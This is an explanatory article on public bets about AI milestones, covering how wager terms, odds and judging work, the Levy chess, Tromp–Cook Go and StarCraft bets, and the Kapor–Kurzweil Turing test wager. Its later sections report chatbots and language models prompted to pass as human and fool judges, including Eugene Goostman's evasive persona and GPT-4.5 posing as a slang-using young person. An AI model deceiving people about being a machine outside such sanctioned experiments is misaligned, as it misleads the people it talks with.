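# Public wagers on human-level AI and how they are judged

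## What a public wager on AI consists of

A public wager on AI is a bet, whose text anyone can read, between people who disagree about what AI systems will be able to do by some date. Scientists, economists, writers and entrepreneurs have made such bets since the 1960s, on chess matches, exam grades, mathematics competitions and the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Some bettors staked only their reputations, while others staked five-figure sums.

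Suppose that in 2010 two colleagues, Anna and Ben, disagree about whether AI will be "as smart as us soon". Anna thinks so, Ben doesn't, and each is willing to bet $100. The claim is too vague to bet on, because ten years later Ben could point to something machines still do badly, Anna could point to something they do better than any person, and both would think they had won. Anna then proposes a claim with a test, a date and a judge: by the end of 2020, a computer will translate a short story of Ben's choosing, and the head of the German department will be unable to tell the result from a professional's work. They can bet on that. Or they may discover that Ben also expects machines to translate that well and meant something else by "smart", which would clarify their disagreement without a bet.

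### From a quarrel to a set of terms

This step is usually called operationalisation, which *Betting*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum whose members often bet with each other, defines as turning a belief into a bet with clear criteria for who wins. The bet usually leaves out part of the original belief. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and prefers to ask for the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. Anyone can look up the score, but a country could lose many points without collapsing, and two people who disagree about the collapse may well agree about the score. *Long Term Bets*, by the blogger Jeff Kaufman (2019), uses a more everyday test. It turns "driverless cars are coming" into the claim that by 2027 he can take one from his father's house in Medford to the Concord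 Scout House.

The terms of a wager are the text the parties agree on. The main term is the milestone, the achievement that either will or won't have happened by the deadline. A good milestone leaves little room for dispute. LessWrong's register of bets includes a small example from physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum and writes about the dangers of AI, bet $25 that the 2014 *Review of Particle Physics* would contain no five-sigma evidence of a Higgs boson (five sigma is the customary threshold for a discovery in physics). Yudkowsky lost, and no judge was needed because the bettors could check the review themselves.

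A deadline can also be an event. The economist Robin Hanson and Joshua Fox have a $3,000 bet on whether emulations of human brains or AI programs built from scratch will prevail. The bet comes due once machines with general intelligence hold most of the world's computing power. They linked the sum to the S&P 500 share index, which should keep it from losing value over a long wait.

An adjudicator then decides who won. This may be the bettors themselves, a friend, a panel or an institution, and the official decision is called the resolution. In *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil planned to have a committee of three judge their bet, with a seat for each of them and a third member they would pick together. A bettor can also make a concession, or admit to having lost, well before the deadline or the formal test.

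Terms also need exceptions for events that don't fit the question. A bet on what will happen if some law passes is cancelled if the law fails. Metaculus administrators resolve a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. Neither counts towards anyone's score. The site compares its criteria to a legal contract, for a reason that applies to any wager. If two people read the same text carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one of them will lose through no fault of their own.

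Finally, a wager specifies who pays whom, when and in what. Another entry in the LessWrong register, between Yudkowsky and a user called MixedNuts, sets $100 in 2012 against $200 in 2112, adjusted for inflation, on the Earth still existing in its current form, with disease, old age, work and natural birth still around. Paying first makes sense when one side expects that there may be nobody left to collect from. But doubling $100 over a century is a return of only about 0.7% a year, so whoever puts up the $100 would do better with almost any ordinary investment, even if they were certain of being right.

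### Odds and the break-even probability

The two stakes don't have to be equal, and their ratio is what lets an outsider read a bet as a forecast. Say a bettor risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b*, and has a chance *p* of winning. On average the bet brings in *pb* and costs (1 − *p*)*a*. Setting the two equal gives

*pb* = (1 − *p*)*a*, and so *p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

A bettor's break-even probability is the amount they risk divided by the sum of both stakes. They expect to make money from the bet only if they think their chance of winning is higher than that.

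| Odds | Amount risked | Amount to win | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even money | $100 | $100 | 50% |
| 3:1, larger stake | $300 | $100 | 75% |
| 3:1, smaller stake | $100 | $300 | 25% |
| 10:1, larger stake | $1,000 | $100 | 90.9% |
| 10:1, smaller stake | $100 | $1,000 | 9.1% |

The break-even probabilities for the two sides of a bet always add up to 100%. A 3:1 bet on a milestone therefore needs one person who puts its chances above 75% and another who puts them below. An onlooker can infer little more than that, because someone who is 76% sure and someone who is 99% sure can both sincerely offer 3:1. Economists also still disagree about how well stakes measure belief.

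The probability *p* is the chance of winning the bet, which is not quite the same as the chance of being right, because judges make mistakes and a badly worded milestone can be met by accident. Adjudication risk is the chance that the ruling goes against the side that was right about the underlying question. At long odds, even a modest adjudication risk matters a lot. Suppose a bettor is 95% sure of the facts but sees a 10% risk of a wrong ruling either way. The chance of winning is then 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%, where the second term is the chance of being wrong and winning anyway. That bettor should refuse to risk $1,000 to win $100, because 86% is below the 90.9% needed to break even in the table, even though 95% is above it.

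### Long Bets

The best-known website for wagers of this kind is Long Bets, run since 2002 by the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit devoted to long-term thinking. Kevin Kelly, who founded Long Bets with the writer Stewart Brand, calls it an "accountability mechanism" in *The Million Dollar Long Bet*.

Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, a person pays $50 to publish a prediction under their real name. The prediction must concern a matter of social or scientific importance, extend at least two years ahead, and include an argument for why it matters and why it will come true. Anyone may challenge it with an argument of their own. The prediction becomes a bet if the predictor accepts the challenger, the two agree on stakes of at least $200 each, and the foundation approves. Kapor and Kurzweil made the first such bet, with stakes of $20,000, and each argues his case at essay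 length in *Bet 1* (2002).

Bettors sign an agreement with the Long Now Foundation, which has to operate, in its own words, "in a nation that outlaws private gambling". Both pay in full at the start, as a tax-deductible donation to the foundation, and neither gets the money back. Each names a charity to receive the winnings. Kapor chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Kurzweil chose the Kurzweil Foundation. If both bettors are alive when the bet comes due and agree on who won, the foundation accepts their decision. Otherwise, the foundation decides.

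The odds are always even and there are no partial wins. The foundation reasons that an all-or-nothing result forces people to write clear terms. But even odds also shut out many interesting opinions. A forecaster who gives an AI milestone a 20% chance when everyone else gives it 1% can't express that disagreement in an even-money bet on the milestone.

Even-money bets at Long Bets are also not quite even, because the foundation invests the stakes and keeps half of the growth. Kaufman gives the example of a 30-year bet of $200 a side, assuming growth of 6% a year before inflation. The $400 becomes $2,297, of which the foundation takes $948 and the winner's charity gets $1,348. In *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019), Kaufman asks how sure a bettor has to be before this beats putting the money into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds and invests a gift until the donor picks a charity.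 Over the same 30 years, $200 in such a fund would grow to about $1,149, so the bettor needs an 85% chance of winning (1,149/1,348) to break even with the fund. Over ten years at the same growth rate, the figure is 64%.

Both sides face that hurdle, so a 30-year bet makes sense to each of them purely as charity only if one thinks the milestone is at least 85% likely and the other thinks it is at most 15% likely. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, also lists the halved growth and the $50 fee as drawbacks of the scheme. People who use it presumably also care about something else, such as the publicity or having an institution that is likely to be around in 2050 to rule on the bet.

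### Private bets and forecasting sites

Many people bet on AI without using the foundation. Two people argue on a blog or forum, one offers a bet, the other accepts in the comments, and the post serves as the contract. They can choose any odds, deadline and judge, and the winner can keep the money, but no institution backs the bet. Kaufman mostly relies on an email confirming the bet, which works when both sides trust each other and expect to stay in touch. For larger sums he has used a joint investment account, but that ties up the money for the whole period and still doesn't fully protect either side if the other cheats or disappears. Making the bet public adds some security, because readers will see if a well-known blogger refuses to pay.

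A bettor on a forecasting site has no single opponent. Manifold, which opened in 2021, is a prediction market where users buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Someone who pays 75 for a share that returns 100 risks 75 to win 25, and the break-even formula gives 75%. The currency is play money called mana, which users can't turn back into cash. Anyone can open a market on anything, and whoever opens it decides how it resolves. Moderators step in only in exceptional cases.

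The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus, where users enter probabilities instead of trading shares at a price. The site publishes their median, giving more weight to recent forecasts, and scores everyone once the answer is known. Only its administrators can resolve a public question. On both sites the forecast changes as news comes in, whereas a wager records the terms two people agreed to on a particular day.

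The sites also run forecasts about the wagers themselves. Matthew Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus forecasters about the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, and Manifold has a market called *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*. Each such question has its own wording and adjudicator in addition to the wager's. The creator of the Manifold market had to add a note that only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation would count. Forecasters who give a high probability are predicting a ruling, and their forecast can differ from their opinion of what machines can do.

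### Why people bet in public

When Long Bets opened, Wired summed up the idea as letting any sceptic answer a grand claim with "Would you bet on that?" According to the LessWrong entry, someone who hears of a bet that looks profitable on their stated beliefs should either take it or change those beliefs until it no longer does. There are exceptions, such as doubt about whether the other side will pay.

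Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who keeps a public list of his wagers, has gone furthest in making this a code of conduct. Caplan's *The Bettor's Oath* (2012), written for the site Econlib, borrows its form from the oath of the Night's Watch in *Game of Thrones*. Those who take it promise to respond to any challenge by betting on their claim, refining it or retracting it, and to give a probability whenever someone asks for one. Losers must pay promptly and stop insisting that they were "really right", and winners must not shame them. Bettors must also state any reservations when they make the bet, not after they lose it. This may be the hardest promise to keep on AI, because someone who loses a bet when a machine passes a test can nearly always say that the machine lacks the ability the test was for. The oath ends by giving a 3% chance that something in it is wrong.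 A reader immediately asked for odds of 32:1, which match that figure because risking 1 to win 32 breaks even at a probability of 1/33, or about 3%.

Other readers had more serious objections. One pointed out that anyone who offers to bet on everything will mostly attract people who know more about the subject, and will lose to them. Another replied that people should stop making claims they wouldn't bet on against an expert. A third worried that a knowledgeable bettor might make public debate worse by arguing badly on purpose to lure opponents in. In *The Silence of the Bets*, Caplan bases his case on a different effect. He argues that careless talkers vastly outnumber careful ones, and that if people were generally expected to bet, the careless would keep quiet and the careful could find and learn from each other.

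In *What a Bet Shows*, Caplan calls most single bets only marginally informative and gives more weight to long records, such as his own, which was then 14 wins out of 14. If each bet were a coin toss, a run like that would come up about once in 16,000 tries. Building such a record on AI wagers is slow because a single one can take decades to settle. Kapor and Kurzweil made theirs in 2002, and its deadline is the end of 2029.

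## Wagers settled by playing a match: chess, Go and StarCraft

The oldest well-documented wager on AI dates from a party in Edinburgh in August 1968. David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, was in town for a workshop on machine intelligence and beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of AI research, in a friendly game. McCarthy said that he couldn't beat Levy himself, but that a computer program would within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong, which was $1,250 at the time according to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982).

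Levy gave a fuller account in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). He was earning £895 a year as a programming assistant at Glasgow University, so he had offered more than half a year's salary. He picked the figure on the spot and didn't expect McCarthy to accept. He had some evidence on his side, having easily beaten a program by Alan Kotok at a conference in the same city a few weeks earlier. McCarthy called across the room to their host, Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's machine intelligence department, and Michie asked for half of the bet. Others joined later.

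| When | Who bet against Levy | Stake added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1968 | John McCarthy and Donald Michie | £250 each | £500 |
| About 1969 | Seymour Papert | £250 | £750 |
| 1971 or soon after | Ed Kozdrowicki | £250 | £1,000 |
| About 1974 | Donald Michie again | £250 | £1,250 |

Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, was so sure of winning that he asked for a five-year deadline, which Levy refused as unfair to Papert. Kozdrowicki worked on a chess program called COKO. When Michie doubled his stake, he added a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped to develop. The final pot was £1,250 and the first £500 was worth $1,250, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

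Levy and McCarthy did not put their bet in writing. They shook hands on a deadline of the end of August 1978 but did not define "beat," which can mean several things in chess. Well before the deadline, Chess 4.5, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University, beat Levy at blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. That might have been enough on a literal reading of McCarthy's remark, but everyone evidently understood the bet to be about a match at tournament speed. Levy saw no point in playing one until 1977, when, in the words of the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, it was time "to defend the human race against the coming invasion."

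### The match in Toronto

The deciding six-game match began at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto on 26 August 1978, five days before the deadline. Levy sat in a soundproof booth, while his opponent, Chess 4.7, ran on a mainframe in Minnesota and received his moves over an open telephone line. Chess programs of the time could find tactics only several moves ahead, so Levy played quiet moves with aims too distant for the program to detect. He checked each move for short-term traps and waited for Chess 4.7 to weaken its own position. Levy (1978) described this as "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully" in his chess column for the Spectator that November.

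Levy's do-nothing strategy nearly failed in the first game. He underestimated a piece sacrifice and escaped with a draw only because the program couldn't win an ending three pawns up. He won the next two games, so he needed only one draw in the last three to tie the match, which was enough to win the bet. With that lead, he tried to beat the program at what it did best, played a sharp and dubious opening called the Latvian Gambit, and lost. He returned to the do-nothing strategy in the fifth game and won, ending the match at 3½–1½. Some sources give the score as 4½–1½, but that would take six games, and Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* records only five. The match ran into September, past the handshake deadline, but nobody seems to have objected.

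McCarthy, Michie and Papert sent cheques but Kozdrowicki never did, so Levy collected £1,000 of the £1,250. Malmsten's forum thread *chess history at the cne* quotes a 1990 book in which Levy was still waiting for the £250, plus compound interest. He had no way to get it because the bet was made with a handshake.

### Levy's defeat

In 1973 Levy had written that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Weeks after beating Chess 4.7, he told Spectator readers that a program might well be world champion "within a decade or two". IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 19 years later. Levy still backed himself in the shorter term, and in 1979 he bet the computer scientist Dan McCracken $1,000 that no program would beat him in the next five years. He won that bet too, beating the reigning computer champion,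 Cray Blitz, 4–0 in 1984, although one of the four wins may have been a forfeit after a hardware fault.

Levy didn't want to bet again after that, but he still wanted programs to try to beat him. He offered $1,000 to the first program to beat him in a match, and *Omni* magazine added $4,000. Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University, won the prize in London in December 1989. Chess for All Ages (2015), which collects reports from the time, dates the news of the last game to 14 December. Levy had predicted that he would lose 4–0, and he did. Chess Programming Wiki attributes the result to blunders and lack of practice, since Levy had given up competitive chess in 1978. Levy thought Deep Thought was stronger than he had ever been.

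Marsland and Schaeffer (1990), in *ComputerChess History*, called this the end of an era and named Go as AI's next test. By their figures, Go has about 10¹⁰⁰ possible positions, compared with 10⁴³ for chess, and the search methods that worked in chess didn't seem to suit Go.

### Tromp and Cook on Go

In 1997 the programmer Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would first play at 1-dan. Amateur grades in Go count down through the kyu ranks to 1-kyu and then up from 1-dan. A 1-dan, also called shodan, is roughly the level of a good club player. John Tromp, a Dutch computer scientist, thought the answers optimistic and doubted that people would give the same ones with $1,000 at stake. According to computer-go.info, a site that records computer Go events, Tromp described himself as a 1-kyu and offered to bet that "I won't be beaten in a 10 game match before the year 2011",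 and Cook accepted.

Thirteen years later, Cook and Tromp still had a lot to settle, and either man could have used any of the open points to get out of the match. The original terms let Cook use any hardware he could bring to the playing site, and nobody in 1997 could say how powerful that would be. Cook took it to mean what a serious hobbyist might own, and the two agreed that $5,000 was a reasonable limit. They later compromised again and let him connect to a remote computer for all but the first two games. Tromp objected to playing three fast games a day, and they settled on 90 minutes a side plus overtime. They also cut the match from ten games to at most seven. Ten days before the start, Cook still hadn't chosen a program, and Zen's author had declined to take part, though Zen was probably the strongest.

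Tromp played Many Faces of Go, running on Cook's laptop, during the London Open tournament at the end of December 2010. He won 4–0 and took the $1,000, as the International Go Federation's *Flying Finn wins London Open* reported, but he felt the games had been closer than the score. According to the British Go Association's *London Open 2010*, he said he wouldn't repeat the bet, because he expected to lose in a couple of years if programs kept improving at the same rate.

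Progress in computer Go sped up during the bet. Programs had gained little from faster computers until 2006, when Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a method based on Monte Carlo sampling. A program using this method plays out many partly random continuations and favours the moves that tend to lead to wins, so more computing power makes it stronger. Tromp's bet looked safe for its first nine years but became much less so in the last four.

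In January 2012 Tromp played a rematch over the internet, this time against Zen, and lost. The American Go E-Journal had announced five games between 13 and 18 January. In *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* (2012), a thread on a Go forum, 24 of 39 voters had picked Zen to win. In the same forum's thread on the first match, *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 had picked Tromp.

Levy's forecast held for eleven years past its deadline and Tromp's for about one, but both men won their bets. A bet with a fixed date pays the same however long after the deadline a machine succeeds.

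### The bettor as the measuring standard

These bets were easy to judge because chess and Go have fixed rules and nearly always produce an indisputable result. It also helped that the sceptic who made the bet was the human opponent, so nobody had to define "master strength" or find a representative 1-dan player.

The difficulty of beating a particular person can change over time. Tromp rose from 1-kyu to a solid European 2-dan during his bet. Zen had reached 3-dan in 2009 on KGS, an online Go server whose grades are only slightly more generous than European ones. So the 1-dan program that Cook's survey had asked about had probably arrived before the deadline, but Cook lost because Tromp had improved. Zen's online grade may overstate its strength, a caveat computer-go.info also raises. Online opponents rarely played Zen more than twice, so they had little chance to learn its weaknesses, while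 someone preparing for a match can study a program for weeks.

A short match is also a blunt instrument. Levy scored 3½ out of 5, or 70%. In the Elo rating system that chess uses, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

and 70% corresponds to a gap of about 147 points. Levy thought that the real gap was at least 200, which predicts 76%, or 3.8 points from five games. He blamed the difference on his experiment in game four, and he may have been right, but five games can't tell 147 from 200.

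Neither Levy nor Tromp was anywhere near the best players in his game. One member of the Go forum reminded the others "just how weak a 2-dan amateur really is". Kasparov lost to Deep Blue eight years after Levy's defeat. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, five years after Tromp's defeat.

The rules of chess don't restrict how a player finds a move. McCarthy raised this in the letter he sent with his cheque. He wrote that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected Levy to lose to an intelligent program and was sorry that all the real progress had come from "brute force", meaning programs that examine huge numbers of positions without much understanding of any of them. If Chess 4.7 had won in Toronto, McCarthy would have won the bet even though the reasoning behind his prediction was wrong.

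### StarCraft and the unwritten term

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, with much of the map hidden from view. On 4 January 2017 José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, bet $100 that "Starcraft pros won't be beaten by a bot in 2018", as he words it in *A list of all my bets*. His opponent was Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who later made a larger bet with the AI critic Gary Marcus. Brundage's *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) lists the forecast behind the bet as a 50% chance that a bot would beat the pros by the end of 2018. Ricón's list gives a single sum and no odds, which suggests even money. If so, Brundage's expected profit was zero by his own forecast.

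They set the decision for 15 May 2019, in case a 2018 result became public only later. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat a professional known as TLO 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and a stronger one, MaNa, 5–0 a week later, but DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019 (Korzekwa 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*). TLO was not playing his usual faction, but MaNa was. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* ranks MaNa about 13th on the 2018 professional circuit.

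Ricón nevertheless lists the bet as "Unclear", because AlphaStar may have won through faster input and the bet "implicitly assumed" a match that was fair in this respect. Input speed is hardly an issue in a board game, where players take turns and an operator can move the pieces for a machine. In chess and Go, as Irpan (2019) noted in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, a program could become superhuman only by finding better moves, whereas in StarCraft it can also win by carrying them out better.

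The usual measure of speed is actions per minute, or APM, which counts every command a player gives. In its second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM to his 270, and its fastest five seconds came to 495 against his 615. Korzekwa found that MaNa hit his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which achieved very little, while AlphaStar hit its peak in battle, directing individual units with perfect accuracy. In 15 recorded games between professionals, Korzekwa found that players usually peaked at 200 to 350 APM in combat, and he couldn't confidently identify anyone above 400 to 450. In every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, its combat peak was nearly 500 or more. AlphaStar could also see the whole visible map at once, while a human has to move a camera around. In January, MaNa won a live game against a version with a camera restriction,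 though that version had also had less training.

Korzekwa is not an expert player and decided by eye which moments counted as combat, but the gap is large enough that speed very probably helped AlphaStar win. AlphaStar would have stayed within human-level caps on both average and peak APM. To rule out a speed advantage in advance, Ricón and Brundage would have needed to cap useful commands during combat, which hardly anyone was measuring in 2017.

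Brundage has the better claim on the text alone, because a bot beat two professionals in 2018 and the terms don't mention speed. Metaculus asked forecasters when an AI would achieve an "impressive defeat" of a StarCraft II professional, and resolved the question to 24 January 2019, the day of DeepMind's announcement. If fairness was part of the bet, Ricón probably won narrowly. DeepMind tightened the limits on AlphaStar's speed and camera in 2019 and tested it against ordinary players online. By October it could beat 99.8% of them, according to Fortune's *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game StarCraft 2* (2019), and DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals estimated that only 50 to 100 people in the world could still beat it.

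An arbiter could have chosen between these readings, but Ricón and Brundage apparently didn't name one. In Ricón's list, which has entries up to December 2025, the bet's status was still marked as unclear more than six years after the date they had set.

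## The Kapor–Kurzweil wager on the Turing test

In 2002, Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, with $20,000 going to the winner's charity. Unlike chess and Go, the Turing test has no official rules, so they had to write some before they could bet. By Kurzweil's account, this took months.

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?" He started from a party game, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version most researchers now use, a judge chats with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which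 is which.

Turing didn't specify who should judge or how skilled the judges should be. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular people, points out that this was a separate forecast, though people often treat it as the pass mark. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing, who described several variants, meant the game as an illustration within a larger argument. In 2002, Kapor similarly asked how a "provocative thought experiment" had become a challenge that people seriously pursued.

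### What the two men argued in 2002

Kapor's main argument was about the range of things people can talk about. In the essays that he and Kurzweil wrote for the bet, he could imagine a machine getting a perfect SAT score or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* (as IBM's Watson did in 2011), because both depend on recalling facts. He thought open conversation would be harder, because so much of it draws on having a body, feelings and relationships. Most of what people learn that way is tacit, meaning they know it but can't put it into words. Kurzweil wanted to educate his machine by having it read. Kapor replied that it couldn't learn from books what nobody had written down, and that it would never fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it".

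Kapor also distrusted the field's record. In the 1980s, investors put large sums into expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, and lost much of the money when the programs turned out to work only in narrow areas. He suspected that comparing the brain to a computer would eventually seem as outdated as earlier comparisons with a telephone switchboard.

Kurzweil argued that written language can express anything people think, and that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence could get a machine through a properly designed test with a competent judge. He estimated the brain's processing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second per connection. He expected ordinary silicon chips to reach that speed before 2020. He thought the software would be harder, and that engineers would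 develop it by learning how the brain works. He predicted that within 20 to 25 years, scanners the size of blood cells could help them by traveling through the brain's capillaries. Once the machine had basic language skills, he expected it to read all of human literature and millions of websites.

Kapor and Kurzweil agreed that responding to emotion would be the hard part for a machine. Kurzweil called it the most complex thing people do and central to the test. He thought a machine could learn it by 2029, but Kapor didn't.

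### How the test would work

Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, a committee of three adjudicates the bet. Kurzweil and Kapor can each serve on it or send a designee. If either is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation looks for someone who shares his views. If the two sides can't agree on the third member, the foundation picks someone with a "middle ground" position.

The committee then chooses three judges and three human foils, the people who compete with the computer to seem human. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. The committee also writes the detailed procedure, whose main purpose is to prevent cheating.

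Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three foils by text message for two hours, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. The judges then vote in two ways, and the computer has to pass both votes.

In the first, each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The computer passes if at least two of the three judges call it human. In the second, each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes if its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two or more foils. The median is the middle value when the three ranks are put in order. Suppose the judges rank the candidates like this:

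| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The computer's median of 2 matches only foil C's, so it fails the ranking test. It would fail even if all three judges had called it human.

The ranking test depends a lot on luck. Suppose a computer imitates humans so well that the judges can't tell it from the foils and rank the candidates effectively at random. Three judges can each order four candidates in 24 ways, which makes 13,824 combinations. The computer passes in 7,776 of them, or 9 out of 16, so a perfect imitator would fail about 44% of the time. Its chance of passing is slightly better than even because a tie counts in its favour.

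If each judge calls exactly one candidate a machine and ranks that candidate last, at 1, the first vote adds nothing to the ranking test. Only one candidate can have a median rank of 1, so a computer that passes the ranking test has a median of at least 2. At least two judges must therefore have called another candidate the machine. The first vote matters only if judges call several candidates machines, or none.

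### The fine print

A test session consists of at least three trials, but Kapor and Kurzweil didn't specify how to combine the results. The choice of rule could decide the bet for a perfect imitator. If it has a 56% chance of passing each of three independent trials, it has an 18% chance of passing all three, a 59% chance of passing at least two and a 92% chance of passing at least one. The committee would have to choose among these rules, ideally before anyone sees a result.

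Kurzweil, his designee, any other committee member or the Long Now Foundation can call a session, and whoever calls it supplies the computer. A bettor or committee member who calls one before the last session in 2029 must also arrange its funding. The foundation can refuse to run more than two early sessions if they become too much work, so Kurzweil probably gets up to three attempts. If two passes out of three trials were enough, a perfect imitator would have a 93% chance of passing at least one of three sessions.

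Kapor and Kurzweil can also change the rules if they both agree, and the committee can change them if either man is unavailable. Changes are allowed only if the rules are inconsistent, conflict with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence, are unfair or can't be carried out. These grounds are broad, but either man can block a change while both are available.

The wager's rules define a human as a person, as the term was understood in 2001, who has no genetic enhancements and whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even through "the use of an external computer". Read literally, that would now exclude most of the people a committee might ask. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, recruited volunteers for a Turing test in Finland, and 55 of the 66 who registered used language models at least once a month. A committee would more sensibly read the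 clause as forbidding judges and foils to get help from AI during the interviews. The computer may simulate biological neurons but may not contain them.

All the candidates may invent their life stories. The computer needs to, because if a judge asked where it grew up, a truthful answer would reveal that it is a computer.

Kapor wins unless a computer has passed the test by the deadline. If the committee never meets, or the third member can't settle a dispute in time, Kurzweil loses even if suitable machines exist. Kurzweil therefore bears most of the risk from the judging process, though Kapor could remove that risk by conceding.

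### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014, the University of Reading made the first widely reported claim that a computer had passed. At a contest it organised at the Royal Society in London, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges in five-minute conversations that it was human. Knibbs, in *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet*, gave the pass mark as 30%, which converts Turing's 70% forecast into a rule for passing. Eugene posed as a 13-year-old boy whose first language wasn't English.

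People congratulated Kurzweil on winning the bet, but he declined to claim victory. He argued that the persona effectively restricted the conversation, and that five minutes was short enough for almost anything to fool a naive judge. He also published his own chat with Eugene, in which the chatbot repeated itself word for word. When he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there, it answered "Not too many" and claimed to have forgotten the exact number.

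Kapor agreed. When the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet, he replied "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The result fell far short of the bet's rules, since the conversations were 115 minutes too short and nobody had ranked Eugene against foils chosen by a committee. Kurzweil's response also made it harder for him to claim victory later based on a short test with a convenient persona.

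Chatbots had long been exploiting short tests. In 1991, the first winner of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, was a program that misled judges with tricks such as imitating human typing errors, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, produced much stronger evidence in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). In their test, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Seeing a real person's answers alongside the machine's probably makes the machine easier to spot, which would make this test harder to pass than Eugene's. In earlier experiments of this kind, interrogators had caught older language models more than 90% of the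 time.

The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games. Each took turns as interrogator and as the human competitor. Jones and Bergen gave some of the language models brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also got a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

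| System | Chosen as the human, with persona | Chosen as the human, without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | not tested | 23% |

If interrogators can't distinguish a system from a person, they should pick the system as the human about half the time. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four when it was prompted to adopt a persona, and about one time in three when it wasn't.

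Jones and Bergen think a pass still counts if the model needed a researcher to tell it how to behave, because every program needs instructions of some kind and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. This seems right for the bet, because the rules define a computer as any combination of hardware and software, and Kurzweil can bring whichever one he likes, presumably including its prompt.

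The obvious weakness was that the conversations were short, typically only eight messages. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, added an experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute games that nobody could end early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, compared with 56% for LLaMa and 17% for ELIZA.

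The 73% and 59% scores came from different models, so the drop doesn't show that longer conversations lower a machine's score. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison. Its score among people recruited online fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the 15-minute ones. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, but it is in the direction that favors Kapor, and his rules allow two hours, which is eight times as long. The 15-minute conversations had a median of 22 messages, so a two-hour conversation at that pace would have about 176.

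### Longer and harder tests

The Finnish test's games lasted longer than Jones and Bergen's and came closer to the length set by the bet. In May 2026, 36 people completed games with no time limit, which took between 30 and 100 minutes. Each wrote questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and saw both answers together. But the judges also had to answer somebody else's questions and asked only about five of their own on average, so they didn't get to question the machine much more than Jones and Bergen's judges did.

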